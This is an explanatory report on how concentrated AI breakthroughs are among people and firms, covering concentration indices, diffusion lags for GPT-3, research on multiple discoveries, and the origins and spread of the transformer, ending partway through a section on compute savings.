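# How Concentrated AI Breakthroughs Are Among People, Teams and Firms

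## What counts as a breakthrough and how concentration is measured

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) relies on a fairly small number of technical ideas. Four of them are central to the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The transformer is a neural network design. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more size, data and computation. Learning from human feedback uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further, and reasoning training rewards a model for working through a problem step by step to a correct answer. A breakthrough here means a technique or finding that most later leading models adopt or depend on. Whether a handful of people and firms produce such breakthroughs, and how quickly others get hold of them, affects decisions by companies and governments. A company deciding what to publish has to guess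 how long a secret would last. A government that wants to slow the spread of a dangerous capability has to know how many groups could build it.

The transformer shows why it is not obvious how to measure concentration, because one firm's employees developed it and much of the industry was building on it within a few years. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Vaswani, Shazeer and six colleagues, introduced the transformer, and all eight did the work at Google. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) listed the ten largest language models that their developers had publicly documented. All ten were transformers, and they came from Google, its sister company DeepMind, Meta, Baidu, Huawei, a partnership of Microsoft and NVIDIA, and others.

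### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers make one in two main stages. In pretraining, they have the network predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and adjust the weights slightly after each error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers fix this by training the model further on examples of good answers or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Human feedback and reasoning training both belong to this stage. Anyone who has the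 finished weights can run the model without repeating the training.

Compute is the amount of calculation a training run uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that training their larger model, which took three and a half days on eight chips, used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 900,000 times as much. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, from twelve developers, including the French firm Mistral, China's ByteDance and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

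### Which ideas qualify

There is decent evidence that a few ideas account for most of the progress, at least in pretraining. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without various improvements and measured how much compute each one saved for the same performance. Most saved less than a factor of two. They then trained transformers and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time) at a range of sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels, they estimated that all the improvements together save a factor of 3,360. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training text accounts for another 3.7. Because these factors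 multiply, their shares are calculated with logarithms, and the two changes together make up 88 percent of the total (log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360)).

The 88 percent figure deserves some caution. The largest model in the experiments had about 29 million parameters (weights), thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues had to assume how developers divided their compute. The calculation also leaves out everything after pretraining, including human feedback and reasoning.

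Listing breakthroughs takes more judgement than the definition suggests. Cottier and colleagues started from a survey of large language models, identified 26 innovations from industry, and counted how many of ten big models had adopted each. They credited each innovation to the earliest publication they could find by following citations. They dropped some whose origin they could not find, such as weight decay, a standard way of keeping weights small that goes back to older statistics. The ranking of firms is also fragile, since removing one innovation, the practice of steering a model with examples in its prompt, makes Meta and OpenAI swap places. Counting adoption works only where developers disclose their methods, and OpenAI had published too little about how it built GPT-4 for them to include it.

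*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) counts only three breakthroughs in 14 years: AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, then the transformer, then large language models. It groups scaling laws, human feedback and reasoning training under large language models. A list that counts them separately is equally defensible, so a finding that three firms made most of the breakthroughs depends partly on which list was chosen.

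### Idea, demonstration, know-how, resources

People who call AI concentrated may mean different things. They may mean the origin of an idea, which is its first statement, or its demonstration, which is the first result that convinced others it works at scale. They may mean the know-how needed to reproduce that result, including tacit knowledge, the practical skill that papers do not convey. Or they may mean the resources needed to use the idea: chips, data, money and staff.

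Whether a breakthrough is concentrated depends on whether the question is about its origin, its demonstration, the know-how to carry it out, or the capacity to use it, and the answer changes from year to year. Suppose that, in the same year, five university groups describe versions of a method that halves the cost of training. Its origin is spread widely. The method gets little attention until one firm spends $50 million to show that it works on a large model, so the demonstration is concentrated in a single firm. The firm publishes the method but leaves out practical details, and perhaps thirty engineers know how to complete such a training run. After a few job changes, those engineers are spread across four firms. Three years later, every graduate student knows the method, but only six companies own enough chips to use it.

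OpenAI published GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies, traces how similar models spread. DeepMind and Google's AI labs already had the engineers, data and chips, but they needed a demonstration that such a model would be so useful and that the gains from scaling were so predictable. Most other groups were limited mainly by compute, and then by expertise. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had read the same papers and tried to replicate GPT-3, but had not succeeded by late 2022.

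The same distinction limits what a thief can gain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how to protect the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems, points out that a stolen training recipe can be used only by those with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out. A thief without them could still sell the recipe to someone who has them.

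### Levels and measures

Concentration is the share of breakthroughs, credit or know-how held by the top few people, teams, firms or countries. A team is a group that worked on a result together. Measured concentration depends a good deal on which of these is counted. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, lists its eight authors in random order as equal contributors, so each holds an eighth of the credit, while one team and one firm hold all of it.

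Researchers also have to decide what counts as one firm. Cottier and colleagues merged the regional branches of each company but kept DeepMind separate from Google, because it ran with considerable independence until the two labs merged in 2023. When a paper had authors at two companies, they gave both full credit. Shares counted this way can add up to more than 100 percent and need rescaling, though only 3.6 percent of the publications in their data involved more than one of the companies they studied.

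Two measures turn such shares into a single number. The simpler is the share of the top firms, usually the top three or four. The other is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

With shares in percent, a single firm holding everything scores 100² = 10,000. Two invented fields show how the measures can part company.

| | Firms' shares of breakthroughs (%) | Top-three share | HHI |
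|---|---|---|---|
| Field X | 30, 30, 20, 10, 10 | 80% | 2,400 |
| Field Y | 70, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 80% | 5,050 |

The squared shares add up to an HHI of 2,400 in Field X (900 + 900 + 400 + 100 + 100) and 5,050 in Field Y (4,900 for the leader, plus 25 for each of the six small firms). The top-three share is the same in both fields, but the HHI is higher in Field Y because only Field Y has a dominant firm. Merging two firms with shares a and b raises the HHI by 2ab, so if a firm with 30 percent of Field X merged with the firm that has 20 percent, the HHI would rise from 2,400 to 3,600. Counting DeepMind as part of Google raises the HHI in the same way.

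American competition authorities treat a market as moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above that, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*. Those thresholds are for judging mergers between sellers, and nobody has calibrated them for ideas. The index's lowest possible score also depends on the number of units counted, because n equal shares give 10,000/n. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) applied the index to national shares of AI papers using twelve units, so its lowest possible score was 833.

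These measures can be applied to resources such as computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the capacity that five leading developers used at the end of 2025, in Nvidia H100 equivalents: about 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. Among these five, the top three hold 74 percent and the HHI is about 2,200. The HHI for five labs cannot be below 2,000, so the five are fairly even despite the high score. The estimates for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that their order is uncertain. Adding every other AI developer would lower all the shares.

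A top share can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a network look more concentrated than it is. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to map business ties among about 9,700 organisations. Suppose the top tenth, 970 organisations, held 85 percent of the ties, split equally. The top-tenth share would look extreme, yet the HHI would be under 10 on a scale that runs to 10,000, because each of the 970 would hold less than 0.1 percent of the ties.

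Lu and colleagues use "concentration" in another sense, to mean a whole field crowding onto the same topics. They measure it with the Gini coefficient, an index of inequality. For keywords in computer science papers, the coefficient rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after the transformer appeared. This kind of concentration can occur without a few researchers holding the credit, since thousands can work on the same topic.

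There are too few breakthroughs, in the strict sense, for any index to measure their concentration very reliably. If four breakthroughs came from four different firms, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) would be 2,500. If one of them were reassigned to another of those firms because of a disputed precursor, the HHI would rise to 3,750.

### Three diffusion lags

A diffusion lag is the time between one group first using an idea or reaching a capability and another group doing the same. People use the term for three different intervals. The rediscovery lag is the time until someone else would find the idea independently. The disclosure lag is the time until the discoverers make it public. The replication lag is the time from disclosure until an outside group reproduces the result.

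GPT-3 has figures for all three lags, but their quality varies widely. Rethink Priorities estimates that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the scaling laws behind it, another group would have discovered one or the other in about six months, with a 90 percent interval of one to 18 months. That is one analyst's judgement about a counterfactual, as most rediscovery lags are, because once a result is published nobody can observe how long independent rediscovery would have taken. OpenAI seems to have published the paper about four months later than it could have. Replication took 23 months, until Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate copy, in May 2022. But DeepMind had produced a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's publication and then delayed its own paper by around nine months, so publication dates alone made it look much further behind than it was.

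The rediscovery lag is the one that matters for secrecy, because it limits how long a firm can benefit from hiding an idea. If rivals would have found the idea in six months, a firm that hides it for two years gets only six months' advantage. (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count this time as part of an insight's "shelf life".) The advantage can be shorter, since a released product may show rivals that something is possible long before a paper explains how.

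Treaties depend more on the replication lag, because somebody has usually demonstrated a capability by the time governments negotiate over it. The open question is then how long a determined outsider needs to catch up and what holds the outsider back. If the obstacle is compute, inspectors can count hardware, and Rethink Priorities judged compute the most tractable input to govern. If it is know-how, inspectors have much less to go on. A compute obstacle also shrinks over time. By the same estimates, the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for Meta's copy two years later, partly because newer chips were up to six times as efficient. If an agreement also restricted publication, the rediscovery lag would matter too, because the agreement would have to hold against people who had never seen the method.

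The histories of the transformer, scaling laws, human feedback and reasoning training each record the authors, the firm they worked for, the earliest known precursor, and how long it took outsiders to first replicate the work, because no single index or lag is adequate for all four cases.

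## Whether discoveries depend on particular people

Usually nobody can observe how much later someone else would have made a discovery, so sociologists have looked for indirect evidence in multiple discoveries ("multiples"), which are findings that separate groups make independently at about the same time. If multiples are common, the groups behind modern AI were probably replaceable, because a rival would have reached the same ideas fairly soon. Particular people and teams matter much more if multiples are rare.

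One old view is that discoveries depend on rare individuals, so that without Newton or Einstein the world would have waited much longer for their ideas. The other is that discoveries are "in the air" and come when there is enough background knowledge, the right tools and enough people interested in the problem. The Psychologist, a British magazine, illustrates this second view with the light bulb. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented lamps in 1879, so a sociologist can argue that the lamp would have appeared even if one of them had never been born.

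### Lists of multiples

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 multiples, or discoveries made independently by more than one person, in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*. The sociologist Robert Merton assembled 264 in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He hypothesized that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), including those that seem to have had only one discoverer. For instance, the physicist Henry Cavendish left many findings unpublished, and others later rediscovered them.

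Merton still thought geniuses mattered. He argued that a scientific genius does the work of many lesser scientists, who would eventually make the same discoveries between them. On this view, losing a genius delays discoveries without preventing them, but a list of multiples does not show whether the delay would be six months or thirty years.

### The Poisson model

The psychologist Dean Simonton asked what the lists would look like if discovery were largely a matter of luck. The Poisson distribution gives the probability that a chance event happens a certain number of times when only its average is known. If λ is the average number of people who independently make a given discovery, the probability that exactly k people make it is:

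P(k) = λᵏ · e^(−λ) / k!

The formula also covers k = 0, the possible discoveries that nobody made. Merton's list contained 179 discoveries with two discoverers and 51 with three. Under the formula, the ratio of triplets to doublets is λ/3, so λ is about 0.855, which determines the rest of the distribution.

| Independent discoverers | Merton's list | Poisson model, λ = 0.855 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cannot appear | 490 |
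| 1 | left out | 419 |
| 2 | 179 | 179 |
| 3 | 51 | 51 |
| 4 | 17 | 11 |
| 5 or more | 17 | 2 |

If the Poisson model is right, nobody made about 43 percent of the discoveries that were possible at the time, which makes it hard to argue that discoveries are inevitable. Simonton drew this conclusion in 1978, according to *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of the psychologist's own papers. The model predicted almost all the variation in both older lists, and it implied so many discoveries that nobody made that scientific progress was largely indeterminate. Simonton also thought that the role of luck counted against the "great genius" theory. A 1979 study of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors gave the most support to chance, followed by the spirit of the times. Simonton's collection of multiples later grew to 1,434.

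The table also shows that the model fits the doublets and triplets, which make up most of the list, but underestimates the number of discoveries with five or more discoverers. It predicts about two, and Merton recorded seventeen.

### The disruption index

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, replaced hand-made lists with citation records. They used the disruption index, which measures how far a paper takes the place of the work it builds on:

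D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, Nⱼ is the number that cite both the paper and its references, and Nₖ is the number that cite only the references. If Nᵢ is 80, Nⱼ is 20 and Nₖ is 100, then D = (80 − 20) / (80 + 20 + 100) = 0.3. That is a high score, since anything above 0.21 puts a paper in the top 2 percent. If Nₖ were 2,900 instead, D would be 60/3,000 = 0.02, even though the people citing the paper had treated it the same way.

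Li and colleagues took 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 that had at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2. They found each paper's most-cited reference and treated papers that had displaced the same reference as multiples. For example, James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the double helix and a paper that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling published the same year both displaced Linus Pauling and Robert Corey's incorrect triple-helix model of DNA. The number of papers per displaced reference had a long tail, in which a few references were displaced by far more papers than a Poisson model predicts. The distribution had the same shape in the Merton and Simonton lists and in 880 cases from the Protein Data Bank, an archive of protein structures.

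They conclude that Merton was right about inevitability even though the Poisson mathematics was wrong. The long tail doesn't really support that, because it suggests that some ideas have many more people pursuing them than others. For a given average, this variation increases the share of ideas that nobody finds. If every idea has an average of one discoverer, then under the Poisson formula nobody finds 37 percent of them. If half the ideas average 0.1 discoverers and the other half 1.9, the average is still one, but nobody finds 53 percent. Discoveries may therefore be close to inevitable on popular problems but far from it on neglected ones.

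It is also doubtful that papers displacing the same reference are independent discoveries. Two papers can displace the same reference decades apart, and the later team may have read the earlier paper. Li and colleagues show that a high-scoring paper and its top reference share a field label 62 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent by chance, but a field such as molecular biology contains thousands of separate discoveries. Even the DNA example is not a clear case of independent discovery, because Watson and Crick had seen X-ray evidence from Franklin's laboratory before they finished their model.

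The index works particularly badly for AI. The transformer paper scores only 0.03, below the cut-off of 0.2. Its most-cited reference is the 1997 paper that introduced LSTMs, which researchers in many fields still cite. The citation database that Li and colleagues used also leaves out conference papers, which include much of the important work in AI.

### Simultaneous discoveries in physics and AI

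The disruption index can also hide simultaneous discoveries, as *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) shows with the J/ψ meson. In November 1974, two teams, led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting, announced the discovery of this particle. They published in the same issue of a journal and cited each other. Without those two citations, the papers would have scored 0.085 and 0.80. With them, the scores fell to −0.11 and −0.64, because the index treated later papers that cited both teams as citing a paper together with its reference.

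Kim and colleagues instead used an embedding, in which a program learns two lists of numbers (vectors) for each paper from long chains of citations. One vector describes the work the paper drew on, and the other, its "future" vector, describes how later researchers used it. Two papers that report the same discovery should therefore have similar future vectors. Among 332,518 physics papers, the researchers found 18,417 pairs from the same year whose future vectors were each other's closest match. They checked by hand the 80 matched papers with more than 300 citations and counted 64 as simultaneous discoveries. In 30 of those, the same authors had spread one finding over two papers, which leaves 34 whose authors acknowledged an independent rival. The method can find simultaneous discoveries, but this check doesn't show how common they are, because it covered only highly cited papers that the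 program had already matched.

Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, applied the same idea to AI, using 36,113 papers submitted from 2017 to 2025 to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Huang calls papers that measurably redirect later research "catalysts" and counts simultaneous discoveries as one type. The search began with 483,809 pairs of papers from the same year that had very similar future vectors. Removing pairs with a shared author left 482,850. Requiring each paper to have at least three citations from other ICLR papers left 334, and requiring both papers to belong to an identifiable topic left 162. Only four of those pairs shared a topic.

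Huang concludes that simultaneous discoveries are about ten times rarer in AI than in physics, and suggests that preprints are one reason. AI researchers usually post papers online months before a conference, so a group working on the same idea sees the rival paper, cites it and presents its own work as a follow-up. In a slower field, the two papers would have been parallel discoveries. Huang also suggests that a field can go through several generations of topics in nine years, which is long enough to settle on one paper as the original. Some papers may also look alike only because they target the same benchmark.

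The preprint explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the low count of independent discoveries is weak evidence about whether AI researchers are replaceable. A group two months from the same result would not be counted as an independent discoverer, even though it would have produced the result only two months later. Parallel work should be easier to see when developers keep their methods private, as they did before several of them released reasoning models within months of each other.

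The ICLR count is also weak evidence. The citation filter removed most of the pool because the program had matched papers that hardly anyone cited, and some of the closest matches were on unrelated subjects. Huang counted only citations between ICLR papers, so the transformer paper, which appeared at a different conference, was never a candidate. Huang's test for a true multiple also requires that neither paper cites the other, which the J/ψ papers would fail. One of the four same-topic pairs passed, but its two papers don't look much like the same discovery. One is a robotics paper on learning which lengths matter when fitting objects together, and the other introduces a benchmark for safe handling by robot hands.

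### From "found twice" to "inevitable"

Even if multiples were common, that would not show that discoveries are inevitable, because a multiple shows only that two groups could make the discovery at that time. The third group might have been a month or ten years behind. If only two laboratories in the world had the right instrument, both might find a new particle in the same week, but without them physics might have waited a decade. AI results that need very large training runs are similar, because few organisations can attempt them. Two groups may also succeed for a shared reason, such as a conference talk that both attended, and then their agreement is weaker evidence of what everyone else would have done.

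Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed out a gap in the theory's evidence. Historians know who succeeded but usually don't know how many others worked on the same problem and failed, so nobody can say how many scientists it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. Merton was arguing against funders who wanted to save money by giving only one grant per problem. He warned that with fewer groups at work, a discovery "may become anything but inevitable".

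Measuring how often rediscovery happens requires a count of all projects, not just a list of striking cases. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 percent said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2 percent said it had happened on their current project. If the average respondent was halfway through, the risk per project was about 2.5 percent. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly all their protein models in one archive, the figure was 2.9 percent.

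Clancy then asks what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If a project takes a year and the chance that someone else publishes the idea is 2 to 3 percent a year, the chance that nobody publishes it for 20 years is 54 to 67 percent (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). This assumes that the risk is constant and all ideas are alike, but Clancy thinks rediscovery is much more common for ideas that people know in advance will be important. That condition matters in AI, where even well-equipped labs did not foresee how useful GPT-3 would be.

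Researchers who learn that someone has beaten them often drop the project, and nobody records how close they were, so these rates probably understate how quickly a rival would have made the same discovery. Merton's lists have the opposite bias because they omit failures, which makes success look more certain than it was.

Wars offer a rougher test, because they cut scientists off from each other for years. After the First World War began, citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85 percent relative to citations to that side's earlier papers, and scientists on the two sides wrote about less similar subjects each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans barely worked on. In about 1990, Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, asked a Soviet colleague for help with a problem he had been stuck on for 20 years, and found that Soviet scientists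 had done a lot of work on such problems.

The Americans in these cases might have been able to find the same results. Many were just working on other things, and Clancy notes that the arrival of Soviet ideas had no obvious large effect on the quality of American mathematics. Leading AI developers are much less isolated from each other. They hire from the same pool of people and work on similar problems, so their ideas probably diverge less than those of Soviet and American mathematicians did.

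## The transformer, 2014 to 2019

Until 2017, most neural systems for translating or generating text were recurrent networks. A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time and updates a fixed-length list of numbers, the hidden state, after each word. Each update depends on the previous hidden state, so the network can't process the words in parallel. This makes poor use of graphics chips (GPUs), which are designed to do thousands of calculations at once. Information from the start of a long sentence can also be lost over many updates, though LSTMs lose it more slowly than simpler recurrent networks do.

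The second problem was especially bad in translation. Early neural translation systems used one recurrent network, the encoder, to compress the source sentence into a single vector, and another, the decoder, to produce the translation from that vector. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that one vector was too small for a long sentence. Their encoder kept a vector for every source word, and for each word of the translation their decoder took a weighted average of these vectors. The network learned the weights from example translations. When it translated "European Economic Area" into French, it put the most weight on "Area" while producing "zone", although "Area" comes last in the English.

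They trained both designs on 348 million words of English and French text and scored them with BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a translation matches human ones. Among models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the old design scored 17.8 and the new one 26.8. The old design got much worse as sentences grew longer, while the new one did as well on sentences of 50 words or more as on short ones.

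Researchers now call this weighted average "attention". In Turing Post's *Who came up with the term "attention"?*, Dzmitry Bahdanau, then an intern in Yoshua Bengio's Montreal laboratory, traces the idea to school translation exercises, in which the eyes move back and forth between two texts. Bahdanau says the idea worked on the first try, and that the team rushed to publish because Google researchers were ahead with a large LSTM translator. Google's translator ran on eight GPUs, compared with one for the Montreal model.

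### Attention step by step

The transformer uses attention within a single sentence, which is known as self-attention. Each word starts as a vector, and the network multiplies that vector by three learned tables of numbers to get three new ones. The word's query is for finding other words that matter to it, its key is for other words' queries to match against, and its value is the information it passes on. Vaswani and colleagues wrote the whole calculation as one formula:

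Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, one per row, and d_k is the number of entries in each key. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. A dot product multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results, so it is large when the vectors match. Softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to one. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total.

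Suppose the network is updating its vector for "bank" in the sentence "river bank flooded". With invented numbers, let the query for "bank" be (2, 0, 2, 0). The keys have length four, so √d_k is 2.

| Word | Key | Value | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Weight after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (10, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 |
| bank | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 10) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 |
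| flooded | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (5, 5) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |

The new vector for "bank" is 0.665 × (10, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 10) + 0.090 × (5, 5), or about (7.1, 2.9). Most of it comes from "river", which lets the network distinguish a riverbank from a bank that lends money. The network computes new vectors for the other two words in the same way, at the same time.

Dividing by √d_k keeps the weights from becoming too lopsided. Without the division, the weights in the example would be 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Real keys are longer (64 numbers in the 2017 model), so the dot products can be much larger and nearly all the weight can go to one word. Small changes to the scores then hardly affect the output, so the network learns very slowly.

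The 2017 model ran eight of these calculations, called heads, side by side in each layer, so different heads could pick up different relations between words. It also added a pattern of numbers to each word's vector to mark the word's position, since the formula ignores word order.

Vaswani and colleagues compared how much computation the two designs need. A self-attention layer needs roughly n²d operations for n words and vectors of length d, and a recurrent layer needs nd². For 100 words and d = 512, that is about 5 million against 26 million. The recurrent layer must also take 100 steps in order, while the self-attention layer needs a small fixed number. Once the text is longer than d words, self-attention needs more operations than recurrence, which is why transformers need a lot of computation for long documents.

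### What the 2017 paper added

Self-attention existed before the transformer. In 2016 Jianpeng Cheng, Li Dong and Mirella Lapata used it in an LSTM for machine reading. The same year, Ankur Parikh and three colleagues at Google built a model that used attention without recurrence to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One of those colleagues, Jakob Uszkoreit, later co-wrote the transformer paper.

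Other groups tried to replace recurrence with convolutional networks, which calculate each position from a small window of neighbouring positions and can handle all positions at once. DeepMind's ByteNet (2016) and Facebook's ConvS2S (May 2017) both translated text this way. Their weakness was in relating distant words, because the number of operations needed to connect two words grows with the gap between them, linearly in ConvS2S and logarithmically in ByteNet. In the transformer, that number is constant.

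Vaswani and colleagues built a translation model without recurrence or convolution and showed that it translated better and took less computation to train. The table compares it with Google's existing translation system, GNMT, and with ConvS2S on two standard tests.

| Model | English to German, BLEU | Training compute (FLOP) | English to French, BLEU | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
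| GNMT (recurrent) | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S (convolutional) | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The big Transformer model beat ConvS2S at English-to-French translation with about a sixth of the training compute. The base model scored below both ConvS2S and Google's GNMT on the same task, but it used less than a fortieth of the compute of either.

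"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the division by √d_k, the multiple heads and the formula for marking positions. The base model scored 0.9 BLEU lower with one head instead of eight, but replacing the position formula with learned position vectors, which ConvS2S already used, made almost no difference. Much of the rest came from earlier work, including the dot-product form of attention and the shortcut connections between layers that make deep networks trainable. The paper's main contribution was to show that attention was enough without recurrence or convolution.

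### The 1991 claim

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist whose student Sepp Hochreiter co-invented the LSTM, argues that the first kind of transformer dates from March 1991. That month he published a technical report on fast weight programmers, in which one network learns to change the weights of another as the input comes in. At each step, the first network multiplies two vectors into a table of numbers and adds it to the second network's weights.

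Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that this is formally equivalent to self-attention without the softmax. The "river bank flooded" example shows why. Without softmax or scaling, the output for "bank" is 4 × (10, 0) + 2 × (0, 10) + 0 × (5, 5) = (40, 20). A fast weight programmer would instead multiply each word's value by its key and add the three results into one matrix:

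W = [10 5 10 5 ; 10 5 0 15]

Multiplying W by the query (2, 0, 2, 0) gives (40, 20) again. This works because each word's contribution depends only on its own key and value. With softmax, each word's weight also depends on how well the other words match, so the network can't add the contributions into one matrix in advance. A matrix of fixed size can also hold only a limited amount, which Schlag and colleagues worked out, while the 2017 transformer keeps every key and value.

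Turing Post replies that Schmidhuber's 1992 paper on the method never uses the word "attention", that the method wasn't made to work, and that nothing shows it influenced the 2014 paper. Bahdanau says the Montreal group arrived at attention independently. The point about the word is weak, since the same idea can have different names, and Schmidhuber did write of "internal spotlights of attention" in 1993, according to akmaier's *Five Months in Munich*, a response to an essay in which Schmidhuber restated the claim in June 2026. akmaier accepts that the 1991 work contained the core computation of linear transformers, but argues that the 2017 paper found a combination of parts and training methods that worked on large amounts of real text, which nobody had done in 1991, when computing was vastly more expensive.

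Schmidhuber therefore has a good claim to having originated one form of attention, but not to having demonstrated it. If Bahdanau's account is right, the Montreal group discovered attention independently 23 years later, and having the idea first gave Schmidhuber no lead in using it.

### How the eight authors came together

Today in the Markets' *Transformers*, a reprint of a Financial Times article, draws on interviews with seven of the eight authors. In early 2017 Ashish Vaswani and Jakob Uszkoreit were talking in a corridor at Google's headquarters about self-attention, which they had been working on with Illia Polosukhin and had tested in early prototypes on English-German translation. Noam Shazeer, who had been at Google since 2000 and was frustrated with existing methods, overheard them and offered to help. The authors remember three separate groups working on parts of the problem before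 they joined forces. The other four authors were Llion Jones, Łukasz Kaiser, Niki Parmar, who had recently finished a master's degree, and Aidan Gomez, an intern from the University of Toronto.

The paper lists the eight as equal contributors, but a footnote on its first page describes different jobs. Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention and started the effort to test it. Vaswani and Polosukhin designed and built the first models. Shazeer proposed the scaled dot product, the multiple heads and the position formula. Parmar built and tested many variants, and Jones wrote the first codebase and the code for running the model efficiently. Kaiser and Gomez then replaced that codebase with tensor2tensor, which greatly improved the results and sped up the research. The footnote describes only Vaswani and Shazeer as involved in nearly every detail.

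Uszkoreit had the central idea for the transformer, but the Financial Times credits Shazeer with most of the work of getting it to run well on hardware. Uszkoreit told the newspaper that getting such a network to run well takes "a giant bag of black magic tricks" that very few people have mastered. The article also credits Shazeer with finding that the model worked better after the team removed the extra features they had tried adding.

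The transformer might have been developed even without the corridor conversation, since prototypes already existed and Uszkoreit had worked on attention without recurrence the year before. Stories told years later, after an idea has become famous, also tend to give more weight to chance meetings than to months of routine work. Still, the conversation probably decided who joined, and Shazeer's skill may have made the difference between a decent result and a record.

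### How the transformer spread

Google researchers posted "Attention Is All You Need" in June 2017 and made their training code public. The base model took 12 hours to train on one machine with eight GPUs, so any well-equipped university laboratory could repeat the experiment. The first outside uses therefore came quickly, and the more important ones followed within about a year.

| Date | Group | Work | Months after the paper |
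|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Harvard | *The Annotated Transformer*, a line-by-line reimplementation for teaching | 10 |
| June 2018 | OpenAI | GPT-1, a transformer pretrained to predict the next word | 12 |
| September 2018 | Facebook | A transformer language model by Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli | 15 |
| October 2018 | Google | BERT, a transformer pretrained to fill in missing words | 16 |
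| February 2019 | OpenAI | GPT-2, a much larger successor to GPT-1 | 20 |
| July 2019 | Facebook | RoBERTa, a replication study of BERT that improved on it | 25 |

OpenAI published a pretrained transformer four months before Google published BERT. Although Google had invented the transformer, it had no head start, at least in public, in pretraining, which turned out to be the design's most important use. Several of the transformer paper's eight authors told the Financial Times that Google was slow to turn the design into products, and all eight had left the company by the time of the article.

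These lags measure how long others took to do something new with the idea, which is longer than they needed to copy it. GPT-1's developers kept only the half of the translation model that generates text, trained it on unlabelled books, and then adapted it to other tasks. A group could have checked the 2017 results within weeks using Google's code.

### How much progress the transformer carried

Estimates of how much compute the transformer saved differ by a factor of about 100. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM by training both at eight sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million weights for the transformers and from 1.6 million to 11.2 million for the LSTMs. They gave each design's learning rate (the size of the adjustments during training) the same amount of tuning, because a badly tuned LSTM would have exaggerated the transformer's advantage.

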